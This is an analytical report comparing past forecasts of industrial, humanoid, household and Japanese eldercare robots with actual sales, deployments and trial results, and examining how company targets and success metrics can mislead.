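Forecasts of robots in operation look even more accurate. IFR (2017) expected 3,053,000 by 2020, within about 2% of the result. But 1.8 million of those robots were already at work when it made the forecast, so it only had to predict the other 40%. Forecasters of humanoids have no comparable installed base to start from.

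IFR predicted less accurately which kinds of robot would sell. In 2016 it expected "human-robot collaboration" to break through by 2019 and the market to be driven by compact collaborative robots, which can work near people without a safety cage. By 2022 these robots had reached 10% of installations, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2023* (2023).

### Trade, cars, electronics and China

Car and electronics makers buy almost half of all industrial robots, so a change in their investment plans can make a forecast badly wrong. Growth in China and the car industry explains much of the early underestimate. Between 2010 and 2015, Chinese purchases grew by about 36% a year, and car-industry purchases worldwide grew by 20% a year as manufacturers modernised old plants and built new ones in emerging markets. A forecaster in 2013 could easily have mistaken the dip of 2012 for the end of the recovery.

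The overestimates began with the trade conflict between China and the United States. Demand for electronic devices fell in 2018, and electronics makers bought 14% fewer robots. In a report published when most of 2019 had passed, IFR still expected total installations that year to match those of 2018. Müller's later growth rates imply that in 2019 electronics makers cut their purchases by roughly another sixth and carmakers by about a fifth. The pandemic followed, and installations then rose by more than a third in 2021.

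In 2023, IFR expected robot sales to withstand a slowdown in the world economy, but they did not. Müller explains that electronics makers bought 20% fewer robots as supply problems eased and companies ran down the stocks they had built up. Weak demand for battery-electric cars also gave carmakers less reason to expand.

IFR's latest forecast was too low this time, because of China. Müller thought growth of around 10% was achievable there in 2025, but installations grew by 20%. Chinese carmakers installed 38% more robots than the year before and metal and machinery firms 44% more, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China installed about 29,000 more robots than it would have with 10% growth, while the world total exceeded IFR's forecast by 26,000.

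ASME says that IFR's data come from projections by its members, the robot makers. Their interest in selling robots can be at most part of the reason for the overestimates, because their forecasts were much too pessimistic for several years.

In its latest release, IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. To reach the 2029 figure, installations would have to grow 7.6% a year from 2025, faster than the average since 2018. Factories would install about 707,000 robots in 2029 if IFR has overestimated as badly as it did in 2018, and about 1.25 million if it has underestimated as badly as it did in 2013. Forecasts for humanoids in 2035 span a much wider range.

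### What the humanoid makers promised

Humanoid makers' promises are harder to score because they mix robots built, robots shipped and production capacity. The 2025 results in the table are Omdia's counts, and the AgiBot result gives the range between the estimates from Smart Analytics Global and IDC. AgiBot's target comes from an interview with its executives in the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

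| Company | Promise | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Several thousand robots built | January 2025 | End of 2025 | about 150 shipped |
| Tesla | A million robots a year | April 2025 | About 2030 | not yet due |
| Figure | Potentially 100,000 robots shipped | Early 2025 | About 2029 | about 150 shipped in 2025 |
| Agility | A factory able to build over 10,000 a year | September 2023 | No fixed year | about 150 shipped in 2025 |
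| UBTech | At least 500 factory humanoids delivered | 2025 | End of 2025 | about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds shipped |
| AgiBot | 40,000 to 50,000 robots shipped | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 | 8,400 to 8,600 shipped by the end of June |

Tesla missed its forecasts by the widest margin. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2025 that the internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year, though he expected only several thousand. In April he predicted that thousands would be working in Tesla's factories by December. In January 2026 he said that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla wasn't using it in its factories to any material extent.

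The forecast that Tesla will make a million robots a year can't be scored until about 2030. Tesla would have to multiply its output by almost six every year for five years to get there from 150 in 2025. There was no sign of such growth in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global attributed more than 97% of 19,100 shipments to Chinese makers, which leaves fewer than 600 for all makers outside China, including Tesla, Figure and Agility. IDC's count leaves around 1,200 for the same group. Both counts may omit robots that Tesla built for its own factories, but Musk has never said that Tesla's robots are doing the work of thousands of people there.

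Figure has better evidence of real work. It signed an agreement with BMW in January 2024 and put robots in the carmaker's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November 2025 it reported that they had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, for over 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour. The running time is about two thirds of the hours that one full-time employee would have worked in the project's eleven months. A humanoid can evidently do a narrow factory job for months, but the project is tiny compared with 100,000 robots.

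Agility's Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins, has worked in a Georgia warehouse for the logistics company GXO since June 2024. Agility said in November 2025 that it had moved more than 100,000 bins, or roughly 200 a day. GXO pays for the work, so this counts as a full deployment. But Omdia put Agility's 2025 shipments at 150 robots, 1.5% of what Agility said its Oregon factory would eventually be able to build in a year.

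UBTech, a Chinese company that sells its Walker robots to car and electronics plants, is the exception, because it seems to have delivered what it said it would. But Michael Tam, its chief brand officer, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the latest Walker was only 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTech was aiming for 80% by 2027. At half a worker's output, the robot in the earlier payback example only just pays for itself before it wears out.

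### Six days on a tablet line

AgiBot has described one of its factory trials in unusual detail. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight of its robots worked around the clock on a line making tablet computers at Longcheer Technology's plant in Nanchang, in south-eastern China. They loaded and unloaded products and moved them between stations, with a precision of 1 mm. They also sorted good products from faulty ones, for which AgiBot claims a 100% success rate.

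If all eight robots ran 24 hours a day for all six days, they worked a total of 1,152 hours, almost as many as Figure's robots worked at BMW in eleven months. That would be impressive for a first factory trial.

The 100% figure is less informative because it covers only the sorting. A robot could sort every tablet correctly and still drop one or hold up the line. AgiBot also didn't say how many products the robots sorted. If a machine makes no errors in n attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is 0.3% after 1,000 tablets and 0.003% after 100,000. On a line that makes 10,000 tablets a day, those rates would mean 30 mistakes a day and about one every three days, respectively.

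All of these figures come from AgiBot. Yao Maoqing, the senior vice-president who described the trial, cited no measurements by Longcheer or an independent tester. He didn't say how many tablets the robots handled per hour or how often a person had to step in. In its list of trends for 2026, IFR says humanoids must match ordinary automation on cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs to compete with it. AgiBot published none of these figures. Six days is also too short to reveal much about wear.

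AgiBot's most interesting claim for a forecaster is that its first workstation took about four months to go live, while copies took one to two weeks each. If Müller is right that engineering is the bottleneck, robots that take two weeks to install would spread much faster than industrial arms have. But copying a workstation is easier than setting up a new task, and the four months are a better guide to how long a new task takes. A company that could teach its robots a different job in two weeks would provide much stronger evidence that they will spread quickly.

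### How a target slips

Companies often miss these targets without appearing to, because the meaning of the number changes between the promise and the result.

People sometimes cite production capacity as if it were output. A factory that can build 10,000 robots a year may build only 150 if nobody orders more. AgiBot's executives mixed up the two in their interview. Zhan Kun, who runs the supply chain, said production capacity took more than two years to grow from zero to 5,000 robots and then six months to reach 15,000. Those figures look like running totals of robots built, since AgiBot had produced 15,000 by June. It would be wrong to read 15,000 as a yearly rate or as the output of 2026 so far.

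Totals can also combine robots a company keeps with robots it sells. Tesla intended its 2025 robots for its own factories, where no outside customer could refuse to pay for a poor one. AgiBot built about 10,000 robots in the six months to June, but IDC counted about 8,600 shipments in the first half of the year. The rest could be in storage, on their way to buyers or collecting training data for AgiBot. None of this would be suspicious, but those robots shouldn't count as sales when a sales forecast is checked.

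Pilots also get reported as deployments. The Shanghai government's article describes the six days at Longcheer as "prototype validation" and, two paragraphs later, as a deployment. Yao said the robots were performing actual production functions, which may be true. Whether Longcheer kept the robots on the line in July and paid for them would be better evidence of deployment than anything that happened in June.

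### The Chinese makers' reply

Outsiders have underestimated Chinese robot makers. Morgan Stanley more than tripled its forecast for China's 2026 humanoid shipments within months. AgiBot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots but only half a year to build the next 10,000, partly because it brought in car-industry suppliers that already knew how to make parts in large numbers. Müller also underestimated Chinese demand for ordinary industrial robots in 2025. A forecast for the whole industry based on Tesla's record would have been far too low for humanoids in 2026.

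This is good evidence that China can produce humanoids quickly, but much weaker evidence that factories want them. Counterpoint's figures imply that only about 2,900 humanoids went into manufacturing in the first half of 2026. Factories probably installed more than 300,000 industrial robots in the same six months, if IFR's forecast for the year is about right.

A company can also beat outside forecasts but miss its own. AgiBot would have to ship at least 31,000 robots in the second half of 2026 to reach the bottom of its forecast range. Counterpoint counted about 16,000 shipments by all makers worldwide in the third quarter. Even if AgiBot had shipped all of them, it would need to ship about 15,000 more by the end of December. It will almost certainly fall short, probably by a wide margin.

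AgiBot's explanation of what limits its growth is close to the sceptics'. Zhan said the main obstacle to wide commercial use was finding more jobs in which the robots make financial sense, though he also mentioned concern about chip supply.

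## Household robots: forecasts against results

Forecasts of household robots have tended to come true if robot vacuum cleaners counted, and to fail if the forecaster meant a general helper. The failures go back at least to the 1970s, when Quasar Industries of New Jersey advertised Klatu as a household robot that would clean, mow the lawn and walk the dog. Klatu couldn't do half of what Quasar advertised, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

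### Scoring the old forecasts

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, made the best-known forecast in "A Robot in Every Home" (*Scientific American*, January 2007). He compared robotics with the personal-computer business of the 1970s and imagined an office worker using a computer to check on robots at home that cleaned the floors, folded the laundry and looked after the worker's bedridden mother. Gates gave no date, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong. Almost twenty years later, floor cleaning is the only one of those jobs that robots do in large numbers of homes.

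South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, according to Gates, though press reports at the time also gave 2020. The networked robots would guard the house, do chores and teach children English. The plan failed even if floor-cleaning robots are counted. People worldwide bought 3.6 million of them in 2015, while South Korea alone had about 19 million households.

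In December 2015 Juniper Research made a much more modest forecast, that more than one in ten American households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from fewer than one in 25. Siegel (2015), in *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*, asked what those robots would look like and do. Most were vacuum cleaners, and the forecast probably came true. It required about 8 million more households to own a robot. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, sold more than 15 million robots between 2016 and 2020, around half of them in the United States, and other brands were selling there too. Some buyers were replacing an old robot, so ownership may have only narrowly passed one in ten households.

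The clearest success is IFR's *31 Million Robots Helping in Households Worldwide by 2019* (2016), which forecast sales of 31 million household robots from 2016 to 2019, although its headline suggests a count of robots in homes. IFR also expected sales of 11 million entertainment robots, for a total of 42 million. It later counted about 16 million consumer robots sold in 2018 and 23 million in 2019. Even if sales in 2016 and 2017 had stayed at their 2015 level, the four-year total would be about 50 million, so the forecast was too low. Part of the excess may come from changes in IFR's sample of suppliers.

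A forecast in dollars also seems to have been too low. Business Insider expected consumer and office robots to be a $1.5 billion market by 2019, according to *17% compound annual growth rate forecast for home cleaning* (Tobe, 2014). Two years later, IFR forecast an average of more than $3 billion a year for floor, lawn and pool robots alone.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Would a robot vacuum count? | Result |
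|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar | 1970s | A robot that cleans, mows and walks the dog | No | Failed |
| South Korean government | Mid-2000s | A robot in every home by 2013 or 2020 | Possibly | Failed |
| Gates | 2007 | Robots for floors, laundry and care, undated | For floors only | Floors only, so far |
| Business Insider | 2014 | $1.5 billion market by 2019 | Yes | Almost certainly too low |
| Juniper | 2015 | Over 10% of US households by 2020 | Yes | Probably true |
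| IFR | 2016 | 31 million household robots sold, 2016 to 2019 | Yes | True, and too low |

Any forecast that simple home robots such as vacuums would sell slowly was wrong. IFR found that floor cleaners made up 96% of domestic robot sales. Its president expected the next generation of robots to open up new fields of work, but ten years later that has barely happened.

### Why vacuums sold and social robots didn't

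Vacuuming suits a robot unusually well because the floor is flat and the machine never has to grasp anything. Early Roombas had no map and bounced around until they had covered most of the floor. A missed patch doesn't matter much, because the robot can run again tomorrow. It can take two hours over a job that would take a person fifteen minutes, since the owner needn't be there. The robots are also cheap: IFR's forecast of $13 billion for 31 million robots works out at about $420 each.

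Doing laundry, washing dishes and making beds have almost none of these advantages. The robot has to grip things, and it can't leave a mistake such as a dropped glass to be fixed on the next day's run.

Jibo and Kuri were household robots that did no chores. Jibo was a talking tabletop robot whose makers raised over $3 million from the public in 2014 and promised delivery by the end of 2015. It reached buyers in late 2017 at $899. The company ran out of money the next year, and owners lost most of the robot's functions when its servers closed. A start-up owned by Bosch, the German engineering company, developed Kuri, a small robot on wheels that took videos and chirped. The start-up took orders in 2017 at about $700, then cancelled the robot in 2018 and refunded customers who were still waiting.

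By then a smart speaker could play music, set timers and answer questions for a fraction of the price, and few people would pay several hundred dollars more for a face or wheels. Two start-ups are too few to prove that nobody wants a robot for company, and Jibo's long delay would have hurt any product. But the two cases do show that early orders are a poor measure of demand, because people are paying for what they imagine the robot will do.

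Companies that make a popular kind of robot can still go bankrupt. iRobot, which did more than any other company to create the market for robot vacuums, entered bankruptcy in December 2025, according to The Robot Report's *2026 State of the Robotics Industry Report*.

### NEO and its remote operators

1X opened orders for NEO, its $20,000 humanoid, in October 2025. Customers reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit, which is an even weaker sign of demand than Jibo's crowdfunding. 1X plans to supply the first American buyers in 2026, then subscribers, and other countries from 2027. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company was still taking pre-orders in early October 2026.

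1X has not published the share of chores that remote operators do, and outside accounts give only a rough idea. When Joanna Stern, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, tried NEO in October 2025, an operator in a headset controlled it for every chore, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. A month later, Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, had not yet seen any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. Both accounts are more than a year old, and robot software has improved a lot since. Still, Salvador reports that 1X promises only "basic autonomy" on delivery.

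1X has a strong financial reason to rely less on its operators. If operators earn $10 an hour, one hour of teleoperation a day costs about $300 a month, or 60% of the $499 subscription. Customers also have a reason to want less teleoperation, since the operator sees their home through the robot's cameras. 1X lets owners mark rooms as off limits and blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report.

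NEO's hardware also limits what it can do in a day. It moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge, as Merritt noted, although it can recharge between chores.

### Figure's thirty rented homes

Figure published the most detailed test of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5. Figure had collected no data in those homes. The test used each home's own sofas and beds, and toys, towels and bedding that were absent from the task training data.

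*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) reports that Figure gave no partial credit. If the robot folded a towel but didn't put it in the basket, that towel counted as a failure. If a person had to step in for safety, the whole trial counted as a failure. Running over the time limit was also a failure. The last column shows results for a robot with the same task training but no pretraining on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

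| Task | Success means | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both sides of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
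| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

A room counts as cleared only if the robot deals correctly with every toy, so the success rate understates how well it handles each one. If its errors were independent, a robot that dealt correctly with 94% of toys would clear a room of 14 only about 40% of the time.

Under the rule, a robot could spend twelve minutes on four towels and still pass, while a person could do the job in about one minute. In one of Figure's videos, it took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

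Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which can also mislead, because only the homes and objects were new to the robot. Figure had already trained it on each chore in other places, and used a separate version of the model for each one. A robot sold to customers would need a way to choose the right version, and it couldn't do a chore it hadn't been trained on, such as cleaning a bath.

Figure ran the test itself, in homes it had rented for the purpose. In *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a 极客公园 reporter who watched the videos thought the homes still looked like thirty well-lit show flats. They are a better test than one show flat, but a rented home is probably tidier than a family's home, and it has no pets to interfere with the robot.

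### Sunday, Weave and other home trials

Some rivals, including the American start-ups Sunday and Weave, build two-armed home robots on wheels instead of legs. Wheeled bases are steadier but can't climb stairs. Weave's first product was a simpler, stationary laundry-folding machine priced at about $8,000. Much like the robot vacuums that succeeded, it did one chore, didn't need to work quickly and had a lower price.

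Sunday has the strongest results so far, also on laundry. In July 2026 it reported that its robot, Memo, had folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62%, because Sunday scored single garments and Figure scored sets of four towels that also had to end up in a basket. As a rough conversion, if failures on each towel are independent, 62% for a set of four means about 89% per towel. Figure's robot would then fail on about one towel in nine, compared with about one garment in 112 for Sunday's. Some of that gap reflects a harder task, because Figure's robot also had to control its balance and put the towels away.

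Sunday published results on 4 December from tests of its Memo robot in 20 occupied homes. The households came from its waiting list, and Memo had not been in any of the homes before. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 jobs over several weeks, with no hardware failures. No remote operator was involved for 99.8% of the working time.

That percentage measures time without operator intervention, so the minutes Memo spent folding a shirt badly would still count as autonomous if nobody stepped in. The figures suggest that operators rarely took over. Interventions lasted less than three minutes on average, so at that percentage a single one would imply at most 25 hours of folding in total, or 48 seconds a garment. Ten interventions would allow up to eight minutes a garment, which is implausibly slow. However, each household used the robot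 only about six times, and one reader asked under the announcement whether folding clothes was all it could do.

Even so, this is the best evidence yet that a home robot can do useful work unattended outside its maker's premises. Sunday chose the households and published its own results, so an independent count of badly folded garments would make the evidence much stronger.

Independent trials in homes are rare and cover less. Robohub's *Visual navigation to objects in real homes* describes a study in which robots had to find an object, such as a toilet, in six unfamiliar homes. A system built from separate learned parts succeeded 90% of the time. A single network trained end to end succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the real homes. The study used an earlier generation of software, and the robots only had to find objects, not handle them. But it shows how far a robot's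 success rate can fall outside the setting it was trained in.

### What makes a home harder than a factory

Salvador reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage when it tested Figure's robots in its South Carolina plant. The parts arrived in a known place and were always the same shape. Households won't install partitions in their kitchens for a robot, and the contents of a kitchen change every day.

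*π0.5* (2025), an announcement by the robot-policy developer Physical Intelligence, calls generalization the biggest challenge in robotics because every home has different objects in different places. Epoch AI likewise found that, across the industry, robots can reliably pick thousands of kinds of object in warehouses, where the surroundings are stable and the task is simple, but become less reliable as the surroundings vary more or the task becomes more complex.

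Soft objects are also hard for robots to handle because, unlike metal parts, they change shape when lifted. A towel can take a practically unlimited number of shapes, and some of its corners are usually hidden. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* adds that furniture leaves only narrow paths and that many actions need both hands. Fragile objects need good control of force, which is why Vargas ranked crushed glassware above walking as a difficulty for home robots.

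Factory workers get safety training, but in a home a toddler may grab the robot's leg, or a cat may fall asleep in the laundry basket. Most wheeled robots can't climb stairs, and a two-legged robot that loses its balance on them can fall on someone. When a factory robot stops, a technician comes over from the next hall, but the owner of a home robot has to call the company.

Households also have less to gain from each robot than factories do. A factory can run a robot for two shifts a day and compare its cost with two workers' wages, while most homes have only an hour or two of suitable chores a day. NEO's monthly subscription would pay for about 17 hours of a human cleaner at $30 an hour, and the cleaner could also clean the bathroom. NEO's purchase price is nearly fifty times the average price implied by IFR's forecast for household robots, so the success of robot vacuums is a poor guide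 to how many people would buy a NEO.

### Do the new results answer the sceptics?

Others in the robotics industry criticized Figure's test. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, noted that the robot failed almost half the time and argued that useful work needs reliability as well as generalization. According to 极客公园, Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, thinks the results prove that imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying examples, does not generalize at all. In his view, a robot generalizes only if it works every time in a new place.

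Both men have competing products, but Zhao is right that 56% is not good enough for a home. Ensslen's conclusion is too strong. The two robots in Figure's comparison had identical training on the chores, but the one that had first learned from Index succeeded almost seven times as often in homes new to both. No test task made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 爱范儿, so the robot seems to have learned something general about handling objects. The evidence no longer supports an older sceptical claim that robots can only repeat what they learned in a particular room.

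Sceptics can still point out that every good result so far comes from a chore that the company picked and trained for, and a house has dozens of chores. Grid Robotics's *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) divides a robot's responsibility into four levels: a single action, a whole task, a sequence of tasks, and a standing role such as looking after breakfast every day. Memo's folding and Figure's bed-making are at the second level, and a housekeeper would be at the fourth.

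This could change quickly in two ways. Companies could train robots on one chore after another, and each new chore may cost less to add, since Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data as Figure's previous model. Or a general AI model could work out how to do unfamiliar chores while doing them. Grid Robotics reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed specially trained robot policies on many benchmarks without any training for those tasks. Neither approach has yet produced a robot that members of the public can leave to do all their housework unsupervised, but a forecaster who assumes that each chore will take as long as laundry did will probably be too pessimistic.

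### What current forecasts predict

Forecasts for general home robots sound as if they disagree more than they do, because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 74% chance of a general-purpose robot that learns from video for under $20,000 before 2030 | Product on sale |
| 1X | NEO reaches US customers in 2026 and other countries from 2027 | Shipment |
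| Tuesday Labs | Voxel reaches US customers in 2028 or later | Shipment |
| Goldman Sachs | Consumer uses make economic sense between 2028 and 2031 | Unattended useful work, by implication |
| Morgan Stanley | 80 million humanoids in homes by 2050 | Unattended useful work, by implication |
| Chris Matthieu | Many homes have a humanoid, but probably not until 2030 | Wide use |

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Voxel, a two-legged robot from a New York start-up, has a projected price of $20,000 and still needs a major hardware redesign, so its planned date is for a machine that doesn't yet exist in final form. The 80 million robots in Morgan Stanley's forecast would be in only a few percent of the world's homes, well short of wide use. Laboratory demonstrations alone could fulfil LEAP's household scenarios. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, is unusual in giving separate dates for a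 demonstration and a product.

Some forecasts are too vague to score. In July, Zhao said that 2026 could be a turning point for autonomous home robots, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Sunday's December results support him if he meant the first convincing home trials, but not if he meant sales.

The boldest forecast, reported in *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025), is from Matthieu, a vice-president at RealSense, which sells depth cameras to humanoid makers. If "many homes" in his forecast means only 1% of American households, that is about 1.3 million robots. If makers delivered 10,000 in 2027, the number 1X hopes to build in its factory's first year, deliveries would have to grow almost fivefold every year to reach that total by the end of 2030. Deliveries in 2030 alone would be about a million, more than the 750,000 humanoids that IDC expects makers to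 ship worldwide that year for all purposes.

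## Eldercare robots: forecasts against results

In March 2009 a Japanese government panel predicted that robots would provide day care and nursing in the country's households within five years, according to The Japan Times (2009). The prediction failed. James Wright, an anthropologist who studies care robots in Japan, cites a 2021 study in which only 2% of 444 people who provided care at home had any experience with a care robot. Nursing homes have bought many more robots, but most are sensors that monitor beds, and very few touch residents.

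Japan is the best place to test such forecasts because its government has set dated targets for care robots and published some of the results.

### Japan's targets for 2020

The New Robot Strategy, which Japan's Cabinet Secretariat published in February 2015, set goals for 2020. The domestic market for care robots was to reach ¥50 billion (about $400 million at the time), and robots that help move people were to eliminate carers' risk of back pain. The share of people who wanted to use robots when caring for someone was to rise from 59.8% to 80%, and the share who wanted robots used in their own care from 65.1% to 80%.

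The English translation links the ¥50 billion to "surgical robots", but the Japanese wording, which NLI Research Institute reproduces, refers to care robots. The back-pain goal was only to end lifting work with a high risk of back pain, according to 2018 slides from the Association for Technical Aids.

Sales of care robots were ¥2.44 billion in 2015 and would have had to grow by 83% a year to meet the market target. The government stopped tracking the target in 2018. In the Cabinet Office's 2024 scorecard, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explains that care homes adopted different devices from the ones it had expected when it set the target in 2013. These devices also sold for about a tenth of the expected price. METI therefore argues that enough devices were sold to have met the target at the expected price.

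If METI's conversion only just reaches ¥50 billion, buyers actually spent about ¥5 billion. Lower prices help care homes, but part of the drop probably comes from their buying simpler machines than METI had in mind, such as bed sensors instead of lifting robots.

A longer forecast has the same problem with definitions. The EU-Japan Centre's *Human Assistant Robotics in Japan* (2016) predicted that Japan's market for nursing-care robots would grow from ¥16.7 billion in 2015 to ¥404.3 billion in 2035, or 17% a year. That starting figure is almost seven times the Cabinet Office's for the same year. To reach the 2035 forecast from the Cabinet Office's figure, the market would have to grow by 29% a year. IFR's figure for the whole world in 2016 was $19.2 million, or roughly ¥2 billion, according to China Daily's *Robots play a role in elder care* (2018).

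METI also subsidised development, spending ¥11.1 billion on a first programme between 2013 and 2017 and ¥2.8 billion on a second between 2018 and 2020. By late 2017 it had thirteen priority categories in six fields: lifting and transfer, mobility, toileting, monitoring and communication, bathing, and support for care work, such as software that combines records and sensor data. The results below come from METI's 2020 evaluation of the first programme and its 2022 evaluation of the second.

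| Goal | Programme | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in care settings | 2013–17 | 144 | 76 |
| Models on sale | 2013–17 | 50 | 32 by October 2019 |
| Devices installed | 2013–17 | 10 | over 9,400 by March 2019 |
| Models on sale | 2018–20 | 7 | 2 |
| Makers certified under ISO 13482, a robot safety standard | 2018–20 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 32 models, eleven are variants of other products and two are on test sale, which leaves 19. The goal of installing ten devices was so modest that exceeding it means little. METI defends the second programme by saying that care robots take five or six years to develop. It expected nine models by March 2023, which would have exceeded the target, but two years after the deadline.

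Its explanation for the missing safety certificates is that most of the funded projects hardly needed them. METI had expected to fund machines that support people's bodies, but about 80% of the projects it chose for the care-robot programme were software, sensors and communication devices, which don't do physical work.

### What care homes bought

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. PwC Consulting's *介護テクノロジーに係る市場動向調査* (2026) gives newer survey figures for residential care, and the number and prices of products on sale. The newer survey covers more kinds of facility, so comparing the two gives only an approximate measure of growth.

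| Device | Homes with at least one, 2017 | Newest figure | Products on sale | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed sensors and other monitors | 14.9% | 47.2% | 48 | ¥200,000 |
| Lifting and transfer aids, all kinds | 7.7% | 15.8% | 23 | – |
| – worn by the carer | 4.7% | – | 12 | ¥180,000 |
| – not worn | 3.3% | – | 11 | ¥780,000 |
| Walking aids, outdoor | 0.5% | – | 5 | ¥200,000 |
| Walking aids, indoor | 0.8% | – | 4 | ¥600,000 |
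| Communication robots | 2.8% | – | 8 | ¥52,800 |
| Bathing aids | 2.9% | – | 25 | ¥1,500,000 |
| Toileting aids | 0.5% | – | 23 | – |

A home with one device counts the same as a home with fifty, even if that one device is in storage, so these percentages are upper limits on deployment.

Monitors are the clear success. A mat under the mattress or a camera detects that a resident is getting up or has fallen, and alerts the staff. TrendForce (2015) quoted an industry consultant who expected wearable robots to drive Japan's care market because they were cheap. Wearable aids for carers are now slightly cheaper than monitors, but about three times as many facilities have a monitor as have any kind of lifting aid. The back-pain goal can't have been met through robots, since only 9.7% of facilities had a lifting aid two years after the deadline.

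Walking aids have done badly. METI funded eight projects to develop indoor aids between 2013 and 2017, and none led to a product. An indoor aid has to be small and light to get around a bedroom, but this makes it tip over more easily when someone leans on it. Some makers of outdoor and wearable walking aids have since left the market.

The best-known companion robot is Paro, a furry robotic seal for people with dementia. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) reports a trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. Residents received Paro, the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or their usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation compared with usual care, but it was better than the switched-off seal only at getting residents to engage with it. Much of the benefit seems to come from having a soft toy.

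No robot in wide use bathes, dresses or toilets a person. Most bathing aids help someone into and out of the bath, and a carer does the washing. Toileting products mostly dispose of waste or predict when a person will need to go. PwC found only one product that helps with the movements of using a toilet. METI's thirteen categories don't include dressing as a separate task. Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that no robot would physically help elderly people with several such tasks before 2028, and so far he has been right.

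The Japanese government's newest target is for 90% of care providers to have introduced "ICT, care robots and the like" by 2029. As worded, Japan could meet this target without progress on care robots, because a provider could qualify with record-keeping software. Already, 56.4% of residential facilities use software or other devices that support care work.

### What robots did to staffing and care

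Nursing homes that buy robots are larger and more likely to have a human-resources manager than those that don't, so in a simple comparison, the effects of good management could look like effects of robots. To avoid this problem, Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies between Japan's prefectures. In 2017, prefectures typically paid half the price of a care robot, up to ¥100,000, but the number of robots they planned to subsidise ranged from none to more than one per nursing home. If those plans were unrelated to local staffing, staffing differences that correlate with the subsidies are probably effects of the robots.

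By this method, homes with robots employed about 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. The whole increase was in staff on flexible contracts, many of them part-time. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to call staff retention a problem, though the fall in turnover wasn't statistically significant. Revenue didn't grow measurably faster, perhaps because most homes were already nearly full.

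The direction of these results is more believable than their size. An average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about twelve more people, which is a large effect for a few sensors. The simple comparison found only 3% to 8% more staff. The survey didn't record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that homes may have replaced full-time workers with several part-timers, leaving total hours unchanged. The study is good evidence that early care robots didn't eliminate jobs, but much weaker evidence that they relieved the labour shortage, because a device that relieved it would let the same number of staff look after more people.

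Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed homes between 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, which provides better evidence on the quality of care. Homes with robots restrained residents less often, and fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers. Their productivity and revenue were 2% higher, according to ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024). I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes* notes that monitors had the strongest link to better care and that the sample was small. These results are correlations, and may arise because well-run homes were more likely to buy monitors.

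### Three robots in one care home

Wright reached a very different conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), after watching a care home near Tokyo try three robots. Staff had to fetch, position and put away Hug, a wheeled machine that lifts a person from a bed to a wheelchair, and they stopped using it after a few days. They had to keep watch over Paro because one resident became so attached to it that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it, and another kept trying to remove its fur. Pepper, a talking humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in.

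Hug is one of the 32 models in METI's evaluation, so it counts towards the programme's results even though this home stopped using it.

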